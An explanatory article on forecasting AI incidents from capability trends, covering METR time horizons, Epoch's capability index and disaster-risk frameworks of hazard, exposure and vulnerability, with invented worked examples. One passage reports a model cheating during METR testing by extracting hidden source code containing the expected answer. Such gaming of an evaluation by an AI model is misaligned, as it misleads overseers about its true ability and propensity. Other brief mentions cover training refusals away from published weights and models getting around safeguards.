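# AI capability trends and the probability of AI incidents

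## Capability trends and incident probabilities as two kinds of forecast

A capability trend is the measured or forecast change over time in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, or in the computing power used to build them. An incident probability is the chance that at least one harmful event of a stated kind happens within a stated period. Researchers, companies and governments forecast both, and in many arguments about AI risk, a capability trend serves as evidence for an incident probability.

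A forecaster might make two claims about next year. The first is that the best available model will complete software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, up from 20 today. The second is that some AI model will shut down a hospital's computer network for more than a day. An evaluator can check the first claim by running one model on a fixed set of tasks. No such test exists for the second, because a shutdown depends on how many people run AI systems, what they ask for, what the systems do unasked, and whether the hospital keeps its backups offline. An older, less capable model could also cause the shutdown if it has far more users than the best one.

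Both kinds of forecast appear together in public debate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on evidence that "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She expects the resulting systems to be able to overpower humanity, which is a capability forecast. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. This incident forecast has a period and a rough severity but no numerical probability, and it groups together two very different events. Mother Jones calls an overthrow that soon an outlier view, even among people who fear such outcomes most.

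### What the capability measures count

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to build a model, is an input. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research institute updated on November 5, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times a year. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. Over the whole period, the trend among the five largest models has risen roughly 10,000-fold.

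Methods improve as well, so compute alone understates progress. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that only the richest laboratory could afford takes about a thirty-sixth of the compute two years later. A forecaster who watches only the largest training runs will miss this decline, which matters for incidents because it lets more people build a system with that capability.

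Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, so models can be compared over a longer period than any single benchmark covers. The record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that feature gained 6 points a year. Individual scores have some error. Epoch AI estimates o1-mini, from September 2024, at 136.6 (90% interval 133.0 to 138.0) and o3, from seven months later, at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). ECI points are not percentages, and there is no known way to convert a 14-point gain into a number of additional harmful acts.

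The Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts growth on OpenAI's internal version of the index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, a little above Epoch's figure. Anthropic's version shows a larger increase in pace. Four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside the company found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The researchers ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and, as of October 2026, attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

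That result warrants caution, partly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones reported. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. The models behind the result are also unreleased, so Epoch's public index could not yet confirm it.

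METR's own measure, the time horizon, expresses capability as a length of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success to that length. In simplified form:

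chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve passes through 0.5, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 0.8. If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success on tasks of that length is about 50% on average, but it varies widely from task to task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's reference person is a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor,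 so someone who already knows the code would need less time.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. More recent accounts put the doubling time at about four months. Growth in the ECI is consistent with this rate. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. Epoch AI also dates an acceleration in both measures to 2024, but found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error.

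Success rates of 50% and 80% are practical to measure, but neither marks the point at which a system becomes dangerous. An attacker who can retry needs only one success, and ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each will succeed at least once 65% of the time. But for a company that lets an agent manage its customer database, even 99% reliability may be far too low. METR does not report a 99% time horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

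### Why the longest measurements are unreliable

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. Similarly, when a student answers nearly every exam question correctly, the examiner learns that the student is good but not how good. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee explains that METR needs hard tasks that a model fails in order to set an upper bound, and that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, solved some of the hardest it had. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

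The long tasks are also the weakest part of the suite. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, there are far fewer of them, and the times humans need to complete them are more often guessed than measured. METR (2026) introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January, but the problem remained. When METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, the new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. The later 16-hour warning applies to this larger suite.

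*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in human task times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope of the trend is therefore more certain than any point on it. However, the doubling time might also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which the reanalysis could not test.

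The same multiple of the horizon can also represent different increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recomputed horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

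The models' conduct during testing is a further problem. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The resulting horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such runs. So a number that people read as pure ability also reflects the model's propensity, meaning how often it does something it should not do, under test conditions.

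METR published its newest update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. Models asked to design new AI evaluations did not produce one that METR's staff considered useful.

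Evidence from workplaces supports this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates from such data that the real-work horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while benchmark extrapolations give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. His comparison is weakened by a problem OpenAI acknowledges, which is that employees may hand over different tasks as models improve, so the same success rate can hide real progress. But that alone can't explain so large a gap, and Epoch found something similar with its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the top two on the ECI, and none met Epoch's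 standard for an employee.

This is only partly reassuring for incident forecasts. Breaking into a computer system is more like a benchmark task than a research job, because the intruder quickly finds out whether the attempt worked. A model can therefore be good at breaking into systems even if it is poor at research.

### What an incident forecast has to specify

An AI incident, broadly defined, is a discrete event in which an AI system's development, use or failure causes harm. This definition is too loose for forecasting, so a forecaster has to specify the type of event, the minimum severity, the place and the period. It also helps to specify who will decide whether AI caused the event, since honest people can disagree about the cause of the same ransomware attack.

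With those settled, the forecaster estimates the expected number of incidents, which is an average and can be a fraction. An expected number of 0.2 in a year means one incident every five years on average, if conditions stay the same. The chance of at least one follows from a standard formula:

P = 1 − exp(−expected number of incidents)

If the year is divided into many small slices, each with a tiny and independent chance of an incident, the probability of a year without incidents is the product of each slice's chance of having none. As the slices shrink, this product approaches exp(−expected number of incidents), and P is one minus the result. P is close to the expected number when that number is small, and approaches 100% without reaching it as the number grows.

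The table applies the formula to a forecast with made-up expected numbers. Each row below the first changes one part of the definition.

| Forecast | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent, without instruction, breaks into an organisation's network and causes at least $100 million in losses, anywhere in the world, within one year | 0.2 | 18% |
| Type: also count break-ins by people who use AI | 0.5 | 39% |
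| Severity: count only losses of at least $1 billion | 0.02 | 2% |
| Place: count only one country, where a quarter of such incidents happen | 0.05 | 5% |
| Period: five years at the same rate | 1.0 | 63% |

The probability ranges from 2% to 63% depending on which event is being forecast, even when beliefs about AI stay the same. Two forecasters who seem to disagree by a factor of ten may be forecasting different events.

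The formula assumes that incidents are independent, but one flaw in a widely used model could cause several together. For a given expected number of incidents, such clustering makes the formula overstate the chance of at least one. The formula does not require a constant rate. Let r(t) be the incident rate at time t, meaning the expected number of incidents per year if conditions at that moment persisted. The expected number over a period is the area under r(t), which goes into the formula as before. If the rate starts the year at 0.2 and grows exponentially to 0.4 by the end, the area is about 0.29 and the chance of at least one incident is 25%. The chance would be 18% if the rate stayed at 0.2.

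### When use grows faster than safety improves

For many kinds of incident it is natural to split the rate in two:

expected number of incidents = number of uses × incident rate per use

In another invented case, people give an AI agent 100 million tasks in year one, and the incident rate is two per billion tasks. The expected number of incidents is 0.2, so the chance of at least one is about 18%. The next year, the developer halves the rate to one per billion. The product is now better and cheaper, and use quadruples to 400 million tasks. The expected number of incidents rises to 0.4, and the chance of at least one rises to about 33%.

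The risk per use has halved, but the chance of an incident has nearly doubled. The developer can truthfully tell each customer that a task carries half the risk it did, while a regulator responsible for the whole country would be right to report that an incident has become more likely. To hold the chance at 18%, the developer would have had to cut the rate of incidents per use to a quarter of its original level. A 90% cut would have lowered the chance to about 8%.

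Growth in use on this scale is plausible, at least inside AI companies. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's use of agents, valued at list prices, reached $2,400 a day in October, up 62% from September. Dollar value is a rough measure of the number of tasks, since prices and task lengths change, but a forecaster who ignored growth in use would leave out one of the two factors in the estimate.

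The calculation does not include a capability score, but capability may well affect both terms, and it can push them in opposite directions. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes on a given task, which lowers the incident rate per use. People then give it more tasks, with wider permissions and higher stakes.

### The steps between a capability score and an incident

A capability can harm people only once someone deploys the system that has it, and deployment includes internal use. The Anthropic models behind METR's November findings were unreleased, so customers could not misuse them, but Anthropic's staff were using them in their work. A forecast based only on released products omits that use.

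The next factor is access, since price, identity checks and filters that block certain requests limit who can use which capability. A developer can withdraw access to a model it hosts, but it cannot recall one whose files it has published for anyone to download.

After capability, the next step toward misuse is a person who intends to cause harm, while the next step toward an accident or an act that nobody asked for is the model's own propensity. Neither can be inferred from a capability score. Propensity is hard to measure even in a laboratory. In the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR believes that the prompts in its test software can also influence the observed rate of cheating. A propensity measured under one set of instructions may therefore not carry over to a customer's use of the model.

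For an incident to happen, safeguards such as the isolation of a test environment, monitoring software, and people who approve an agent's actions in advance also have to fail. Volume matters here too, because a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests lets through 10 out of 1,000 and 100 out of 10,000. A stronger model may also find a way around a safeguard that stopped a weaker one.

The last step is harm, which depends on what the system reaches. Risk analysts distinguish the source of danger (the hazard) from the people and systems in its path (exposure) and how easily they are damaged (vulnerability). The same intrusion might disrupt a firm with tested backups for an afternoon but force a hospital without them to cancel operations for a week.

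## Risk frameworks that separate hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The division of risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability comes from work on floods, earthquakes and other disasters. Seismologists can estimate how hard the ground will shake (the hazard), but the death toll also depends on where people live (exposure) and how they build (vulnerability). A moderate earthquake under a city of badly built houses may kill far more people than a strong one in an empty desert. Writers on AI have borrowed the division because a forecast of what models can do is likewise not enough to predict how much harm will result.

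### Definitions from disaster and climate work

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) publishes the standard vocabulary, which the UN General Assembly adopted in February 2017. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) defines disaster risk as the potential for deaths, injuries and damaged assets in a specific period, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". The definition does not specify how these four factors combine.

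*Understanding disaster risk*, on UNDRR's PreventionWeb site, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the situation of people, buildings and other tangible assets in hazard-prone places. Capacity is the strengths and resources a community or organisation can use to manage the risk, such as a hospital's rehearsed plan for working without computers. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or assets more susceptible to a hazard's effects.

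Elsewhere on the same site, the parts become factors. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk* gives the formula

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

and also describes risk as the result of an interaction, without distinguishing the two. GFDRR's *Impact and risk*, which documents a risk-assessment method from the Global Facility for Disaster Reduction and Recovery, uses the same product.

Saying that risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability is a much stronger claim than saying that the three interact. Both imply that risk vanishes if one part is absent, and PreventionWeb's *Exposure* makes this point about hazards in places with nothing to damage. But multiplication also implies that halving vulnerability halves the risk, whatever the hazard. Suppose raising a house on stilts cuts flood damage by 90% in 30 centimetres of water, but by only 10% in three metres. No single number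 for the house's vulnerability is right for both floods. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was a real case of this kind. According to PreventionWeb, everyone exposed to the waves was at risk, regardless of income or social class. Analysts may still multiply, but only under conditions that limit how the parts affect one another.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, treats climate risk as an interaction between hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The IPCC says this framing emerged in its special report on extreme events and its Fifth Assessment Report. Viner (2020) points out that the Fifth Assessment's glossary did not clearly state that the interaction changes over time. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), which the IPCC has not formally endorsed, gave report authors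 a revised definition. It defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems, with the risk from climate impacts resulting from "dynamic interactions" between the three factors. The IPCC now also includes people's responses, which can change all three.

Much of this guidance applies to AI forecasts almost unchanged. Reisinger and colleagues tell authors not to write "risk" when they mean probability, and not to claim that climate change increases flood risk if they have looked only at how often floods happen. Damage can fall while floods become more frequent, for instance if people build defences or move away. A study that holds exposure or vulnerability constant should say so, since a change in either could reverse the result. Anyone who infers a rise in AI risk from a rising capability index alone makes the same mistake of ignoring exposure and vulnerability.

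The IPCC also has a neutral term that AI forecasters lack. The IPCC's *Annex I* (2023) defines a "climatic impact-driver" as a physical condition, such as a rainfall extreme, whose effects may be harmful, beneficial or neither. Reisinger and colleagues reserve "hazard" for conditions that an assessment finds harmful to something in particular. By this standard, an AI capability is an impact-driver. The ability to find flaws in software helps both a company repairing its product and a criminal breaking into it, so it becomes a hazard only in relation to particular users and targets.

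Even within disaster work, frameworks draw the lines between hazard, exposure and vulnerability differently. In INFORM, a risk index published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, physical vulnerability counts as part of "hazard and exposure", and "vulnerability" covers only social and economic fragility. A building's weak walls would therefore raise the vulnerability score under UNDRR's definition but the hazard-and-exposure score under INFORM. Scores from two frameworks may not be comparable even if both are labelled "vulnerability".

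### How writers on AI have used the division

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas applied the division to threats to humanity's survival in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018). They argued that researchers had concentrated on hazards, such as a supervolcano, a nuclear war or a misaligned AI system, and had therefore considered too few policies. Their typology starts from vulnerabilities and exposures. Weaknesses in technology and social arrangements can accumulate until society can no longer survive a shock it would once have withstood. They also warned that work on spectacular hazards could leave humanity more susceptible overall if it drew attention away from those weaknesses. The argument is conceptual, but it implies that AI risk could grow even if capabilities do not advance.

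*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, draws on hazard analysis and systems safety to help machine-learning researchers judge whether their work makes extreme outcomes less likely. It groups safety research into alignment, robustness, monitoring and systemic safety, and the first three correspond fairly well to hazard, vulnerability and exposure. Alignment makes a model less hazardous, robustness makes it less vulnerable to attacks and unusual inputs, and monitoring limits exposure by revealing a hazard early. Vulnerability here is largely a property of the AI system, whereas in disaster work it is a property of the people and assets in a hazard's path. Hendrycks and Mazeika also ask whether a piece of research improves safety relative to general capabilities, since a method that makes models slightly safer and far more capable may worsen the balance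 between the two.

*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024, *Philosophy & Technology*) applies this framework to AI most directly. It starts from the European Union's AI Act, which defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. The paper keeps that definition and divides risk further into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, because each suggests different remedies. It describes risk as always resulting from the "interplay" of all three, and so agrees with the IPCC rather than with frameworks that literally multiply them.

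The examples show that the main source of risk can be hazard, exposure or vulnerability, depending on the system. For a system that detects skin cancer, it is mainly hazard, because a wrong diagnosis can kill. Recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a website shows, do less harm to any one person but influence almost everyone online, so the main source is exposure. Social robots in care homes and classrooms usually pose a low hazard and involve few people, but those people are old or very young, so the main concern is vulnerability.

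General-purpose models make the analysis harder, because nobody can list in advance all the uses people will find for them. Zanotti and colleagues suggest limiting the number of users at first, watching what happens and expanding later. They acknowledge that some harms may appear only at the scale of a whole society, so a small trial will miss them, while a trial large enough to find them also puts more people at risk. Their analysis can help a regulator choose whether to work on hazard, exposure or vulnerability. It has no scale for any of the three, so a regulator cannot use it to estimate how much a given measure would lower the risk.

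### A formula for the likelihood of misuse

Engineers who assess nuclear plants need numbers. In probabilistic risk assessment, they trace the sequences of events that could end in damage to the reactor core and estimate how likely each sequence is. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, bring the method to general-purpose AI. Because there is little failure data, they have assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. For misuse, the likelihood breaks down into three terms:

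P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse given capability) × P(harm given misuse)

Multiplying these probabilities is better justified than multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability. If harm requires misuse and misuse requires the capability, the formula follows from the rules of probability, even when the parts influence one another. But a change in capability may alter the two conditional probabilities, so an analyst who updates P(capability exists) can't just reuse last year's figures for them.

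P(capability exists) covers only part of the hazard. P(misuse given capability) covers most of the rest, including whether anyone with access wants to do harm and can get past the developer's safeguards. P(harm given misuse) combines exposure and vulnerability in one figure. A low figure could mean either that there are few targets, which calls for keeping their number small, or that the targets have good defences, which calls for maintaining them.

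The three-term formula omits harm without misuse, such as a break-in that nobody asked an agent to attempt, or an unintentional error in a medical diagnosis. It also has no term for severity. Wisakanto and colleagues fill some of these gaps in their wider framework, where they estimate severity separately, trace how harm spreads through institutions, and distinguish systems that succeed at something harmful from systems that fail at something useful.

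### One model under four sets of conditions

Suppose a model can break into computers through a known flaw in a widely used file-transfer program. The developer offers it either to 500 vetted testers or to 500,000 members of the public. Each tester has a 1 in 50,000 chance of using it to attack a hospital during the year, and each public user has a 1 in 10,000 chance. An attack succeeds 20% of the time if the hospital has not patched the program and 0.2% if it has. These figures are invented. The table shows their product, which is the expected number of break-ins, and the chance of at least one incident, calculated with the earlier formula.

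| Who has the model | Expected attacks in the year | Chance of at least one break-in, unpatched | Chance of at least one break-in, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 vetted testers | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 500,000 public users | 50 | over 99.9% | 10% |

The model has the same capability in all four cases, yet the chance of a break-in ranges from 2 in 100,000 to near certainty. If nine in ten hospitals install the repair and attackers choose their targets at random, the public release still has a 66% chance of leading to a break-in, and the unpatched hospitals account for more than 90% of the expected break-ins. If attackers search for unpatched hospitals instead, the chance rises back above 99.9%.

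Patching clearly belongs to vulnerability, but access is harder to classify. Zanotti and colleagues treat limiting users as a way to reduce exposure, which makes sense for a chatbot that might manipulate the people who talk to it. In this example, however, the victims are hospitals that never used the model. Under UNDRR's definition, the hospitals' computers are the exposed assets, and wider access increases the hazard by making attacks more frequent. The chance of a break-in is the same under either label, as long as the analyst counts access only once. Counting it under both would multiply the effect of a thousandfold difference in users by another thousand.

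In the three-term formula, P(harm given misuse) has to be the chance of harm from all of the year's misuse together. For the public release, the capability exists and at least one attack is almost certain, so P(capability exists) and P(misuse given capability) are both close to 1. Using 0.2%, the success rate of one attack on a patched hospital, as P(harm given misuse) would therefore give an annual chance of about 0.2%. That is about a fiftieth of the correct answer, because the public makes some 50 attacks a year.

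The order of events also matters. If testers find the flaw first and hospitals install the repair before the public release, the chance in the year after release is 10%. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, it is over 99.9%. A decision about access can therefore also change vulnerability, the kind of dynamic interaction the IPCC definition describes. The benefit may not last, because a later model could find new flaws and use them to break into hospitals that had repaired only the old flaw.

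### Why capability does not fix the hazard

PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk* explains that the hazard in a disaster risk assessment is the probability of experiencing an event of a certain intensity at a certain place. An AI model's capability score relates at most to intensity, because it indicates how serious an act the model could carry out. How often such acts happen depends on the model's propensity to carry them out and on its users' intentions. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarks struggle to show how readily a system will use its measured abilities to pursue a goal.

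As models make fewer errors, the hazard from incompetence shrinks, but the hazard from competence, such as skilled deception, may grow. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms and find it harder to assess. Standard tests can measure a system's errors, but there is no standard list of harmful things a system might do well. Forecasters can therefore treat a falling error rate as evidence of lower risk only for incidents caused by errors.

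Safeguards also determine how much of a capability reaches the world, and authors assign them to different components of risk. Zanotti and colleagues count limits on a model's answers as reducing hazard, and antivirus software and spam filters as reducing users' vulnerability. They also count restricting the use of language models for medical diagnosis as hazard reduction, although it could equally count as exposure reduction because it takes patients out of the model's reach. In the scheme that fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's research areas, monitoring reduces exposure. UNDRR's vocabulary has a separate term, capacity, for an organisation's ability to respond and recover. The three-term formula divides safeguards by timing. Those that prevent misuse lower P(misuse given capability), and those that limit its effects lower P(harm given misuse).

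A forecast depends on whether "hazard" means the danger before or after safeguards. A model that refuses requests to write attack code may look like a low hazard, but if its developer publishes its weights, someone may be able to train the refusals away. If that happens, the hazard rises sharply even though the capability score stays the same. Analysts can avoid this confusion by recording capability, propensity and safeguards separately and stating which safeguards their estimate assumes.

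### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, with names such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework", that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. Typically, the developer describes a dangerous capability, tests new models for it, and commits to specific safeguards if a model has it. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI classed a model's cybersecurity capability as "High" if the model could automate entire cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. That threshold does not measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

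In the hospital example, all four cases would therefore fall on the same side of a capability threshold, although their probabilities differ by a factor of about 50,000. Other industries set limits on the probability itself. Wisakanto and colleagues cite aviation, where the strictest requirements limit the chance of catastrophic failure to less than one in a billion per flight hour.

Critics object to company frameworks on several grounds. The risk categories are so coarse that very different dangers end up at the same level. The scenarios concentrate on misuse and particular technical capabilities, and neglect combinations of capabilities and interactions between AI systems. The tests compare what a model can demonstrably do now with fixed milestones, so they give little warning of a sudden jump in capability. Without quantifiable thresholds or enough outside review, a company can interpret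 its own rules loosely. These criticisms predate the newest versions of the frameworks, but the first would apply to any threshold that only describes a capability. Organisations such as SaferAI have started to build models that convert capability scores into expected harm, which would supply the estimate that such thresholds lack.

The three-way division reveals another weakness of capability thresholds, which don't measure exposure or vulnerability. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors vary one aspect of a situation while holding the others fixed, and they observe that a rise in society's vulnerability could suddenly allow existing AI systems to do much more harm. Neither that change nor a thousandfold increase in the number of users would trigger a capability threshold.

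The case for capability thresholds is mostly practical. A developer can test a model before release, when there are no incidents to count. Estimating the probability of harm at that stage would require guessing how many attackers will try, which targets they will choose and how well those targets will defend themselves. A company that wants to release its model has a motive to choose convenient guesses, and an outsider would find them harder to check than a test result. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes limits on risk as more principled but too difficult to evaluate reliably for now. It recommends that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

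A flood authority works in a similar way when it closes a road once the river reaches a mark on a gauge. The authority can choose the mark based on the probability of drowning, and the person at the barrier then needs only to read the gauge. Capability tests are a less reliable gauge. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a failed attempt may mean that the testers did not find the right method. A developer therefore has reason to set the trigger well below the capability level it fears. It also has to revisit the trigger as conditions change, just as the authority would move its mark if the town spread onto lower ground. A trigger that was cautious enough for 500 vetted testers may be far too high once 500,000 people can use the same model.

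## When the parts of risk can be estimated separately, and when change prevents it

A forecaster can write the incident rate at time t as the product of three factors:

r(t) = E(t) × h(t) × v(t)

E(t) is exposure, measured here as units of use per year. h(t) is the number of hazardous events per unit of use, meaning acts or failures that could cause harm. v(t) is the chance that such an event causes harm, which depends on how vulnerable its target is. All three may change over time. Adding up r(t) over a year gives the expected number of incidents, which the earlier formula converts into a probability.

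For a past year, the equation is true by arithmetic. If people used a system 100 million times, and two hazardous events happened, one of which caused harm, multiplying the factors gives one incident. Forecasting is harder because the estimates usually come from different sources, such as a sales projection for use, laboratory tests for hazardous events, and a survey of hospitals' backups for vulnerability. The risk is separable if a forecaster can combine these estimates without losing effects that the factors have on one another.

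### Change by itself is not the obstacle

The earlier AI agent had 0.2 expected incidents in its first year. Suppose that one in ten of its hazardous events causes harm. This time, its use only doubles in the second year, better training cuts hazardous events per task by 30%, and better backups cut the chance of harm from 10% to 8%. The expected number of incidents becomes 0.2 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224, and the chance of at least one rises from 18% to 20%. Although all three factors changed considerably, the forecaster only needed to know the size of each change to update the estimate.

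Some experts on nuclear power hold that its risk is unknowable, because the industry changes its plants and procedures after each serious accident, so the next accident happens in a different kind of plant. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) disagree in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. They model each year's accident count as the number of reactors in operation times a rate per reactor, and let the rate rise or fall exponentially. For accidents that cost at least $20 million in 2013 dollars, the rate has fallen since the 1970s to between 0.002 and 0.003 per reactor per year. An average over the whole period would overstate the recent rate, because it includes the early years, when the rate was higher.

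The median cost of an accident fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but extreme losses became more prominent. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents in the database. A forecaster who followed only the falling accident rate would have missed this shift towards extreme losses. Wheatley and colleagues could detect it because they had 44 accidents above the threshold before 1980 and 59 after. They could also treat accidents at separate plants as independent, an assumption that is harder to defend for AI agents that are copies of one model.

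An average rate per use can also mislead when the mix of uses changes. Suppose 90 million of an agent's tasks are routine and cause one incident per billion, while 10 million involve access to company networks and cause 11 per billion. The overall average is two per billion. If network tasks grow to 50 million, the old average gives 0.28 expected incidents, but the correct figure is 0.64, even though neither kind of task has become more dangerous. Estimating each kind of use separately and adding the results avoids this error. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) describes the insurers' version of this method, which sorts firms into groups with similar risks and multiplies the size of each group by its own time-varying rate.

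For language models, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested how well a small trial predicts the risk from much heavier use. A developer may try a few thousand queries before release, while users later send billions a day. For each test query, the researchers estimated the chance that the model would produce a given harmful output, such as instructions for making a toxic gas. If that chance is p₁ for the first query, p₂ for the second and so on, the chance of at least one harmful output from n queries is

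1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from a few unusually effective queries, which a small test will probably miss. So the researchers took the ten highest values in the test, fitted a line to how the highest values grow with the number of queries, and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A forecast with that wide a margin is still far more informative than a test that only records no harmful outputs.

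The result covers only growth in the number of queries, because the test queries and the simulated deployment queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues point out that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, and that users may put a more capable model to new uses. In both cases the risk per query changes as well as the number of queries, so the original test no longer measures that risk.

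### When capability raises both use and hazard

A more capable model may attract more users and be able to do more damage each time someone uses it. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In convenient units, exposure and hazard are both 1 in the first future and both 5 in the second, while vulnerability is 1 in each. Average exposure and average hazard are both 3, so multiplying the averages gives 9 expected incidents. But the first future has 1 × 1 = 1 expected incident and the second has 5 × 5 = 25, so the true average is 13.

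The missing 4 is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together:

average of (E × h) = (average of E) × (average of h) + covariance of E and h

If a better agent instead gains users because it makes fewer mistakes, one future might have an exposure of 1 and a hazard of 5, and the other an exposure of 5 and a hazard of 1. Exposure and hazard still average 3 each, which multiply to 9, but the risk is 5 in both futures. Separate averages may therefore overstate the risk of accidents caused by error and understate the risk of attacks that require skill.

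Such errors can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a second system has exposure and hazard each fixed at 2.5, which gives 6.25 expected incidents. Multiplying averages gives 9 for the agent whose errors fall as its use grows, so a forecaster who uses this method will rank that agent as the greater risk, although its true average is 5.

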